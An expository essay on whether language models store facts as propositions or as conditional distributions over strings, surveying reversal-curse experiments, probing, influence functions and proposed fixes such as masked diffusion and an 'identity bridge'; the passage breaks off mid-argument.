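# Do language models store facts as propositions or as conditional distributions over strings?

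## What are the two descriptions, and where do they disagree?

A language model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail, in a new conversation, to name that woman's son. A person who had learned who Tom Cruise's mother is could normally answer both questions.

Failures like this one contribute to a dispute about what a language model keeps from its training text. Some hold that it keeps only which words tend to follow which. Others hold that it keeps facts, in a form that stays the same when a question is reworded, reversed or translated.

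### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single characters such as punctuation marks. A string is a sequence of tokens considered apart from its meaning. Given a string, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), most of the probability might fall on "be". To produce longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the result.

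These next-token probabilities settle the probability of any whole string, by the chain rule of probability theory:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns "Neil" a probability of 0.6 after the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Once "Neil" is added to the text, it assigns "Armstrong" a probability of 0.95. The continuation "Neil Armstrong" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, presents this factorisation as central to next-token prediction. The rule holds for every probability distribution over strings, whatever mechanism produces it.

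In a language model the mechanism is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts each next token in human text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so whatever the model has kept from its training text must be in them. Activations are the temporary values of the units as the network processes a particular string. A last set of weights turns the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into next-token probabilities that add up to one. Two sentences with the same meaning pass through the same weights but produce different activations. Much of the dispute is about whether those activations share a part that represents the common meaning.

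### What a proposition is, and four ways to be independent of context

A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one. For example, "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands" express the same proposition. One common account identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which it is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar account to compare the information that people and models deliver. On such an account, "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and "Rwanda is north of Burundi" express one proposition, because they are true in the same possible worlds. Philosophers who think propositions have ordered parts would say the sentences express two.

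If a model stored a fact as a proposition, it should be able to produce that fact however the question is asked. Questions can vary in at least four ways, and a model could handle some of these variations but not others.

The most familiar difference is that a proposition stays the same however it is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. A proposition is also independent of direction, but in the Tom Cruise case the model can recall the fact in only one direction. Independence of language would let a model use something it learned from English text to answer in Swahili.

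The fourth kind concerns the surrounding text and the apparent speaker. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) points out that a question about Rwanda's southern neighbour followed directly by its answer, with no other context, is not an especially likely piece of text. The answer becomes much more likely when the question appears in something like a film script, with names before the lines, so developers of early question-answering systems put a hidden preamble before the user's question that introduced a knowledgeable AI agent and showed it answering a few easy questions.

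Failures of the fourth kind are probably the weakest evidence against a stored fact, since an actor who knows the capital of Germany will still say "Hamburg" if the part requires it. A stored fact is harder to reconcile with a model that changes its answer when only the grammar of the question changes.

The question of how models store facts still arises even if their outputs do not express propositions, which is the view *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends. People group together sentences that mean the same thing, and we can ask whether anything inside the network corresponds to such a group.

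### The string description

The string description is the view that conditional distributions over strings are the full and best description of a model's stored knowledge. Its classic source is Shanahan's paper. Shanahan argues that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow them, given the statistics of the vast public body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question.

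Shanahan then adds two more prompts. "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star". To a human reader, Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about a fictional one, and the nursery rhyme involves hardly any fact beyond the occurrence of the words. The model performs the same operation in all three cases. Word sequences that have the form of a proposition are special to human readers but, in Shanahan's view, not to the model.

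His main claim is that even if a model "knows" which words typically follow which, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He considers confusing the two a category mistake. To illustrate the difference, he notes that one can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to speak of knowing that twinkle twinkle little.

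The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, since the rhyme contains no fact to know. But a stored fact could still lie behind the prediction in the Burundi case. A person can recite the rhyme from memory of the sounds and name Rwanda's neighbours from knowledge of geography, and an observer who saw only the words could not tell that they were produced differently. Shanahan separately argues that a model on its own cannot check its words against the world, so its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth. This bears on whether a model can have beliefs, but facts can be stored without any such check, as the location of Burundi is in a printed atlas.

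Shanahan finds it acceptable to say that a model encodes or stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the idea that a model is "just" a next-token predictor in a weighty metaphysical sense. He writes that he should have said many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. His concern was when words like "belief" are appropriate. The strongest version of the string description therefore goes beyond what Shanahan, its best-known source, now endorses.

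### The proposition description

Three years before Shanahan's paper, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether a language model could replace a database of facts. Such a database stores triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They counted a model as knowing this fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation drawn from Wikidata and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap.

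The best model was BERT-large, released by Google in 2018. Unlike a chatbot's model, BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of the gap, but its output is still a probability for each token given other tokens. Across 41 relations from Wikidata, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. A baseline that always guessed the most frequent answers for a relation scored 22.0%, and a conventional fact-extraction system, given generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%.

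The average combines very different scores for different kinds of relation. On one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5%, against 1.8% for the guessing baseline. On many-to-many relations, it scored 24.3% against 22.0%. A habit of naming popular answers could explain most of the many-to-many score but very little of the one-to-one score, though the latter covers only two relations. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT might have learned associations from words that occur together, without "understanding" the sentences.

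The proposition description says that a model's stored knowledge is best described as propositions that do not depend on the wording used to retrieve them. The test does not establish this, although the comparison with a database suggests it. Models had to predict only the object, so the test did not check whether they could recall the subject when given the object. Fierro and colleagues observe that the procedure also credits a model with a fact if a single phrasing succeeds. Petroni and colleagues did try ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact in a sample, and BERT's rankings varied less than those of most other models, but they noted that BERT had probably seen many of those sentences in training.

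The two descriptions disagree about one step in their reasoning. They found that some templates worked better than others, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models know. Similarly, a database that stores a relation as "works-for" would return nothing to a user who typed "is-working-for". Calling the scores a lower bound assumes that there is one fact behind the templates, which a clumsy template fails to reach. Someone who holds the string description will answer that each template is a different string with its own distribution, so a low score on one of them doesn't underestimate anything.

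### What is in dispute

These results don't contradict the claim that a language model outputs conditional distributions over strings, and no result could, because the claim is true of every language model by construction. It would also be true of very different programs, such as an older kind that stores a table of countries and their neighbours and uses rules to turn the entries into English, French and Swahili sentences. That program's outputs have probabilities too, so in principle one could use the chain rule to write down its next-token distribution for every possible string.

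That list would be correct, but it would leave out the table. The table is why the program's French and English answers agree, and why correcting one entry changes all of them together. So the dispute is about whether the string description is complete, and whether it best explains what a model does, including what it will do with a sentence nobody has tried. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that developers do build these systems by next-token prediction, but that citing this alone leaves ordinary questions about their answers open. A real language model may contain nothing like the table, in which case the string description could be the best one available.

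Training a language model to predict tokens doesn't settle whether it has facts. Millière and Buckner, who coined the term "redescription fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), find two mistakes in the popular argument that such a model only predicts tokens and so cannot have facts. People who argue this way overlook fine-tuning, the later rounds of training in which developers adjust the model towards helpful and accurate replies. They also confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

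The point about fine-tuning is weaker in a dispute about stored facts. Shanahan had already considered it, using the example of an invented politician called Boris Frump. Before fine-tuning, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or a crude insult, and afterwards with "a well-known politician". He says the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens, slightly skewed. The point about objectives is much stronger. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make a parallel case about grammar. They write that inferring that a system can represent only strings because it learned from strings is like inferring that people can represent only sound patterns because they learn language from sound. They cite experiments in which models represent grammatical structure in ways that carry over between languages.

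But that evidence concerns grammar, and a network could have an abstract grasp of subjects and verbs while still storing its facts about Burundi separately for each phrasing. The reply to the fallacy rebuts a bad argument against stored propositions without showing that models store them. Millière and Buckner accept this when they refer the reader to experiments on trained models. The reply also leaves open what makes an internal state correct. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that the standard is the training text, so if the text repeats a popular error, a state that helps the model repeat it is working correctly. On that argument, even an internal state that represents the world would not be a belief.

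### Nominalist and realist readings

Suppose a model correctly answers every question about Rwanda's southern neighbour, in any wording or language. We can still understand the claim that it represents the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda in two ways. On the nominalist reading, the claim describes a family of similar dispositions to turn one text into another, with no single internal state causing them. On the realist reading, a single internal state or structure stands for the proposition and causes the correct answers across wordings.

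The labels "realist" and "nominalist" come from the old dispute about universals. Realists held that all red things share one thing, redness, while nominalists held that they share only a name or a resemblance. Millière and Buckner use "realism" for a related question, whether models have beliefs and desires. Shanahan belongs on neither side, because he firmly declines to make metaphysical claims of this sort.

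The nominalist reading resembles established views in the philosophy of mind, such as dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for a dispositionalist, to believe that P is just to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A nominalist can thus agree that a model's answers are coherent and that talking about facts helps predict them. Futrell and Mahowald come close to a middle position on grammar when they write of "Real Patterns" whose status depends on how much they help us understand brains and models.

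We can't tell which description is right from a model's behaviour alone. A model could answer every wording of a question correctly because it has many separate dispositions that happen to agree. It could also store a single fact but answer one wording incorrectly because that wording failed to retrieve the fact. Researchers therefore look inside the network, using two main tools.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. (Petroni and colleagues use "probe" differently, for their set of gap-filling sentences.) To find out whether a model's activations encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers record the activations on many sentences, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the information is present, though the model may not use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language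 Models* (2026) also cautions that two networks can arrange their activations in similar patterns while responding to different properties of the input.

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state. Researchers change the state and see whether the output changes as they predicted. When they erase the information about singular and plural, for example, models get worse at matching verbs to subjects. In another experiment, researchers took a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello and altered the activations that stood for one square of the board. The network's next moves changed to fit the altered position. Both tools also raise the question of what makes an internal state a representation.

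To apply the test to a fact, researchers would find a state that they can alter so that the model completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Tanzania". They would then test for the same change in other wordings, in French, in the reverse question, and in the middle of a film script. If the change appears in all of these, that would give considerable support to the realist reading, and if it appears only in the original sentence, to the nominalist reading. The result may also be mixed. If the change carries over to new wordings but not to the reverse question, it would be misleading to speak of one stored fact without saying which questions it covers.

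## Why does a model trained on "A is B" fail to answer with A when asked about B?

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can learn to supply B when given A (a direct question), but it does not supply A when given B (a reverse question). *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its usual name and opened with the case of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, whose son a model could not name.

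### Thirty invented facts in each order

Real celebrities make a poor test because outsiders don't know which sentences a model saw in training or in which order. Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short sentences pairing them. In one set of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In a second set of 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

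The researchers then tested each fact with ten wordings not used in training. On the description-first facts, the largest model (175 billion weights) gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. On the name-first facts, it scored 50.0% when given the name and 0.0% when given the description. The 50.0% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name.

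A model could score zero even if training had made the correct name a thousand times more probable, because another answer could still rank first. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. In eleven of the runs, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. With only thirty names per run, the test could have missed a tiny effect, but not one close in size to the effect on direct questions.

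The researchers tried to make the models generalise by varying the training settings, switching to the Llama-1 family, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but the reverse scores stayed at or near zero. The problem doesn't depend on the word "is" either. In another experiment, they trained Llama-1 models on instructions in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Models trained with the question first answered more than 80% of held-out questions as instructed, while those trained with the answer first stayed below 7%, which the researchers attributed to chance.

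The best-known figures come from a test of GPT-4 on real people in "The Reversal Curse". When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When then asked to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. (A chart in the same paper gives 28%.) The 79% is a share of all the parents requested, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied. This selection favours the direct question, because GPT-4's score on those pairs in that direction is 100% by construction.

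Developers may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were still much better at naming parents than children. Berglund and colleagues call the celebrity result tentative because they could not inspect the training text. They guess that few documents mention the parent first and the famous child second.

### Models trained only on invented biographies

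Fine-tuning adds a little text to a network already trained on a vast amount, and it might store facts less thoroughly than ordinary training does. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with a name and then gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and worked for Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The training data therefore included the biography of each person in the test and the same kinds of questions about other people, but no questions about that person.

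Models answered direct questions accurately if the biographies were varied enough. With five differently worded versions of each biography and the sentences shuffled, mean accuracy was above 96.6%. The ten reverse tasks gave one or more of a person's details and asked for the name. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question listed all six details and asked only for a first name. Shuffling the sentences and starting each with the full name made no difference, nor did using fifty times as many people or models 5.5 times larger. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some details before the name, and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that the question is then no longer a reverse one.

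They also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the number of the given verse, say 9:5, subtracting one, and then reciting verse 9:4. None of these steps requires recalling text backwards, because online Bibles print numbers before and after each verse.

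Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot serve as databases, answering a question Petroni and colleagues had raised four years earlier. Their experiments support this conclusion for the models and training text they used, but not for all generative models. They also mention ways of rewriting the training text that help.

### Three names and one description

If a model gives B a high probability after A, probability theory doesn't require it to give A a high probability after B. A small example with invented numbers shows this.

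Suppose there are three names, A1, A2 and A3, and the model is equally likely to begin a sentence with any of them. Training on "A1 is B" has left it with these probabilities:

P(B | "A1 is") = 0.9

P(B | "A2 is") = P(B | "A3 is") = 0.01

When someone types "B is", the model gives A1 the probability P(A1 | "B is"), which is one factor in the probability of the string "B is A1". The chain rule relates the probability of a string to the conditional probabilities of its parts, but it doesn't relate the probabilities of two different strings with the same meaning, such as "B is A1" and "A1 is B". P(A1 | "B is") can therefore stay at 1/3, as it would in a model never trained on the fact, and the distribution is still coherent.

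The same model can identify A1 by another route. Put each name in turn at the front and work out the probability of the whole sentence:

P("A1 is B") = 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3

P("A2 is B") = P("A3 is B") = 1/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0033

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence began with A1, given that it continued "is B", is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.0033 + 0.0033), or about 0.978. For the model, this is separate from the probability that A1 comes next after "B is", which is 1/3, though an English speaker would hardly distinguish the two. The model uses only the 1/3 probability when it completes "B is".

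So the reverse information is in the distribution, but to recover it someone has to supply a list of candidate names and run the model once for each. If there were 1,000 names, and each one other than A1 had a 0.01 probability of leading to B, A1's share would fall to about 0.083, which is still 90 times the share of any other name. Names also differ in how common they are. If the model began sentences with A2 a hundred times as often as with A1, "A2 is B" would be the more probable sentence, and one would have to rank the names by P(B | "A is") alone to get the right answer.

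Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, build a general account on this point. The joint probability of two tokens can be split up in two ways:

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

A sequence of D tokens has D! such factorisations, one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted. For a true joint distribution, they all multiply to the same value. But left-to-right training optimises a network's predictions in only one order, so its probabilities in another order may multiply to a different value. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse. The reversal curse is one instance of it.

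One experiment used pairs of "keys" and "values" made of arbitrary tokens. A left-to-right model returned the value 100% of the time when given the key, but returned the key 0% of the time when given the value. The failure therefore doesn't require a relation such as motherhood, or any logic.

The account explains why the training objective doesn't force a model to answer reverse questions, but not why models fail to answer them. The objective didn't reward Berglund's models for the ten held-out wordings either, yet they handled those well when the order was the same as in training. Something about the network must let it generalize easily to a new wording but not to a new order.

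### What a training sentence changes in the network

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much the probability of a given completion would change if a given text counted for a little more in training. They searched for the texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". These texts nearly always contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by Washington's name. In the larger models, this pattern held even though the exact phrasing varied a great deal.

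They then made up a republic called Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated the influence of different sentences about him. Reworded sentences kept their influence if they kept the meaning and mentioned Pfaff last. Sentences with a changed meaning had less influence. Influence also dropped when the sentence began with his name, and deleting "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" from that sentence made no further difference, so all the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff". A sentence that began with the name made the name a little more likely in general but did not connect it with the office.

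The same thing happened with translation. The texts that most helped a model with 52 billion weights translate a passage from English into Mandarin usually had the English first. In one example, swapping the two languages line by line reduced the influence from 0.116 to 0.030. Mandarin text with no English in it had an influence of 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how a network's layers divide the work. The lower layers turn the words the network has received into more abstract representations, while the upper layers work out the details of the next word. In "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the lower layers process the office and the upper layers produce the name. In "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the lower layers process the name. The layers don't share weights, so what the lower layers learn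 about Washington as an input does not directly change how the upper layers produce his name as an output. Paraphrases that keep the same order use the same layers for the same jobs, which would explain why models handle rewording easily.

Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation based on training. A training step on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the step depends only on how well the network predicted B from A, not on whether it will later need to answer questions about B.

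Both explanations are hypotheses. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions estimate the effect of small changes near the finished weights, so they might miss a process over the course of training by which a model learns to generalise across word orders. Berglund and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li, partly fill this gap by training models on one order and testing them on the other. Their experiments used small sets of invented facts or small models, while Grosse and colleagues used a large model and real training text. The results agree despite these differences, which makes them considerably more credible.

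### Is the trouble order, or the word "son"?

The celebrity case tests two abilities at once. To get from "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to an answer about her son, a model has to start from Pfeiffer's name instead of Cruise's and know that "son" is the inverse of "mother" when the child is male. A model that didn't know how the two words are related would also fail.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of inverting the relation from the effect of reversing the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on generated sentences about families. For most families, the text stated each fact in both directions ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"), but for the test families it gave only one. If the text says that A is the father of B, the question "Who is the son of A?" requires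 the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, from A to B. The question "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation in the text but reverses the order, from B to A.

The models' accuracy rose above 95% in the best settings on questions about the son, but peaked at around 50% on questions about the father. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance of inverse relations caused the failure. Relations that are their own inverse, such as friendship, showed the same gap between the two orders. The gap almost vanished for facts about people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders.

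A peak of 50% is still much better than the scores of zero in the older experiments. Perhaps the thousands of families described in both directions helped a little, although the 30 facts stated in both directions in Berglund's dataset did not.

The 95% score may overstate how well the models learned inverses, because a model that merely linked A to B could answer "Who is the son of A?" while mostly ignoring the word "son". With 2,000 training families, enough for the high scores, the models failed almost completely when a prompt introduced two new people as father and son and asked for the inverse. They learned to do this only when trained on more families. This doesn't weaken the evidence that order matters, which comes from the low scores on "Who is the father of B?", a question that requires no knowledge of inverses. Zhu and colleagues caution that their text came from templates and that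 they did not test for order bias in models trained on ordinary text.

### Reversing what is in the prompt

A model that fails on a reverse question after training can answer it when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed the original GPT-3 models three solved examples, then gave them an invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. Researchers have since studied the difference between learning from a prompt and learning by training directly, as in the controlled study *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025).

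The result shows that the models can make sense of a reversed sentence, but not quite that they deduce "B is A" from "A is B". When a prompt contains both the name and the description, a model can find the description and copy the name next to it. Zhu and colleagues warn that this sort of matching may explain some of the success in their own prompt tests. When the fact appeared only in training, the model has no text to search and must rely on the changes training made to its weights.

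*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested an intermediate case, in which the prompt contains the possible answers but does not state the fact. Six chat models were fine-tuned on Berglund's invented people, each on a mixture of name-first and description-first facts. On open questions, the model wrote its own answer and was scored on the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in its reply. Multiple-choice questions offered four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range across the six models, in per cent.

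| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | the description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | the description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | the name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

The models show the reversal curse on open-ended questions. When given multiple-choice options, they do about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, provided the training text put the name before the description. They must have stored something that links the description to the right person, although they could not produce the name without the options.

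The third row shows a stranger result. When the training text put the description before the name, as with the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", the same models could give the name when asked directly but did no better than chance at picking it from four options.

Lin and colleagues explain both results by the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked some of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the sentence nearly always had a person's name as its subject; the lowest share was 70.5%. A model with this tendency will go through the options and recall what it can about each person. This works for facts learned name first but fails for facts learned description first, because recalling those from a name is a reverse task. One model, given the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne, and three other names, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies"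 and chose him.

The models don't seem to have just picked the option that appeared most often alongside the description. If they had, it shouldn't have mattered whether the name or the description came first in the training sentences, and they should have done as well on the description-first facts as on the name-first ones. But they scored at chance on the description-first facts, and training on those facts alone for twenty rounds instead of three did not help.

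Going through the names is close to the calculation with A1, A2 and A3. The options supply the candidates, and the model can test each in the direction it learned. Lin and colleagues did not show that the network compares probabilities this way, but the result is what one would expect if it did something similar.

### From the curse to the string description

The reversal curse may not prove that language models store facts as conditional distributions over strings, though it can seem to. The argument that it does is that a proposition has no direction and what these models store does, so they must store the probability of B after A rather than a proposition.

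The weak point is the inference from what a model can produce to what it has stored. In a printed telephone directory, anyone with a name can find the number in seconds, but anyone with only a number has to read the whole book. The directory still records whose number it is, even though sorting by name limits how people can use it. A defender of stored propositions can say that the network likewise contains the fact, filed under A. This also accounts for the finding that the right name was no more probable than a random one, because sorting by name gives no help at all in finding a number's owner. The multiple-choice scores support the comparison, since a list of names lets the models check a few entries instead of searching the whole book.

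The defender has other replies, but they are worse. Berglund and colleagues mention that a language model predicts what people would write, so it might have inferred that B is A and still not "tell us". That fits badly with the models' probabilities. Someone who began a sentence with "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" would most likely finish it with the director's name, so a model that had made the inference should give that name a higher probability than a random one. The defender could also argue that propositions have ordered parts, so that "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise" express two propositions and the model has merely failed to infer one from the other. But on any view, the question "Who is the father of B?" concerns the same proposition that "A is the father of B" expresses, and the models did badly on that question.

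The directory reply weakens the proposition description, which implied that a stored fact would be available however one asked, not just when asked about A. A result from Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that access is even more limited. Their models needed 10,000 training examples to reach 75% accuracy at saying whether a person was born in an even or an odd month, even though models could learn to name everyone's birth month without error. They did well only if they wrote the month down first. This task involved no reversal, yet the models could hardly use the fact until they had produced it as text, which is roughly what the string description predicts.

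Yet the string description doesn't predict the curse. It describes a model's knowledge as a set of conditional distributions, which is true whether P(A1 | "B is") equals 0.98 or 1/3. To get a prediction, its defender has to add a claim about how training on one string affects the others. The obvious claim is that training affects only that string and strings that share its words in the same sequence. This would explain the reverse scores, but the models also answered direct questions in wordings they had never seen, and sentences about Zorald Pfaff kept their influence through repeated rewording and lost it when the meaning changed. If the models stored only particular word sequences, rewording should have mattered more.

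The experiments support a link from A to B that holds across many wordings but that the model cannot follow backwards. Neither description mentions such a link. A realist can still ask whether one internal state underlies the answers to all wordings of the direct question, because the reversal curse is not evidence against that. The curse is evidence against the claim that the same state also answers the reverse question, at least in models that have read the fact in only one order.

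## Does removing the reversal failure give the model one fact or two?

Researchers have found several ways to get a model to answer reverse questions. A model that succeeds may use one stored fact for both answers, or it may have learned a second link, from B to A, in addition to the link from A to B. Its answers would be the same either way, so researchers have to examine how each method works and what it changes in the weights.

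### Reversed text and hidden words

The simplest way to remove the reversal failure is to add reversed sentences to the training text. A model trained on "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" as well as the original sentence is directly trained to produce her name after the film's. Some methods generate the added text automatically by reversing or reordering the pieces of each sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, warn that adding reversed text can distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases by hand. If the model then answers correctly in both directions, that is no evidence that it stores a single fact, because the training text supplied both directions.

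Masked training, as with BERT, hides some of the tokens and trains the network to predict them from the text on both sides. A sentence written only as "A is B" can therefore train the network to predict A from B as well as B from A. Developers can do something similar with a left-to-right model by placing a copy with gaps before the complete copy, as in "___ is B. A is B." The model has then already read B when it predicts A in the complete copy.

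Masked diffusion models also learn by filling gaps, with a random share of the tokens hidden during training. To generate text, they start with only gaps and fill them in over several steps. These models suffer much less from the reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that they are trained to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) find this explanation incomplete in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. In training, the gap is to the left of B ("___ is B"), but in the reverse question it is to the right ("B is ___"). The explanation also has to show how training on the first arrangement helps with the second.

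Their explanation, worked out for a network with a single layer, multiplies two numbers. If B is at position j, it adds this amount to the score for A at a gap in position i:

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A as an answer. It comes from the model's weights and is the same wherever B appears. The attention weight α(i, j) controls how much position j contributes to the prediction at the gap. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and "B is ___" uses the same Y(A, B) with a different attention weight.

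Jeon and colleagues tested this with one-layer models trained on pairs of letters, where a lower-case letter always came before its capital partner. They then put the capital first and asked for the lower-case letter. Across four sequence lengths, the diffusion models got between 34% and 56% right, while left-to-right models got 0%. Changing how the network encodes position changed the result as the theory predicts. With sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 11.5% when position altered what the capital letter contributed, 43.1% under a common scheme where position affects only attention, and 99.8% under a scheme where position shifts the attention scores by a fixed amount.

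In these models, the link from B to A works in two word orders. The link from A to B is a separate number, Y(B, A), which training raises when B is masked. Nothing in the argument requires the two numbers to be related. A diffusion model could therefore answer direct and reverse questions equally well and still store two links for each fact.

### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (February 2026) remove the reversal failure by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which carry no information about who is married to whom. They use neither reversed facts nor gaps. They prove that this is enough for a one-layer network under strong assumptions, such as fixed attention weights and a vector for "wife" that is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband".

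The proof concerns a matrix that says how strongly each input word supports each output word. For one couple, after training on "Alice's husband is Bob", its entries can be simplified to these:

| | Alice as input | Bob as input |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice as output** | 0 | x |
| **Bob as output** | 1 | 0 |

The 1 is the forward link. The reverse link is x, and no training sentence constrains it, because Bob never appears as an input. Many values of x would fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on which of them gradient descent (the usual training algorithm) reaches. In networks of this kind it tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of the matrix are multiples of one another. For a two-by-two matrix the norm is

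√(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|)

For the matrix above, this comes to 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. With a hundred couples, a whole block of the matrix becomes zero in the same way. When asked for Bob's wife, the model then gives every woman the same score and can only guess.

The identity sentences change the two zeros in the table to ones, because Alice must now lead to Alice and Bob to Bob. The norm becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). That is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so the smallest matrix now has a positive reverse link that no sentence in the training text stated. (Bob as an input then supports Alice and Bob equally, and the relation word has to decide between them.)

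It is hard to say whether this matrix contains one fact or two. The forward and reverse links are separate entries, so we would count two links if we looked only at the entries. But when all four entries are 1, the two rows are identical and a single component of the underlying weights can generate the whole matrix, so we would count one link if we looked at the weights.

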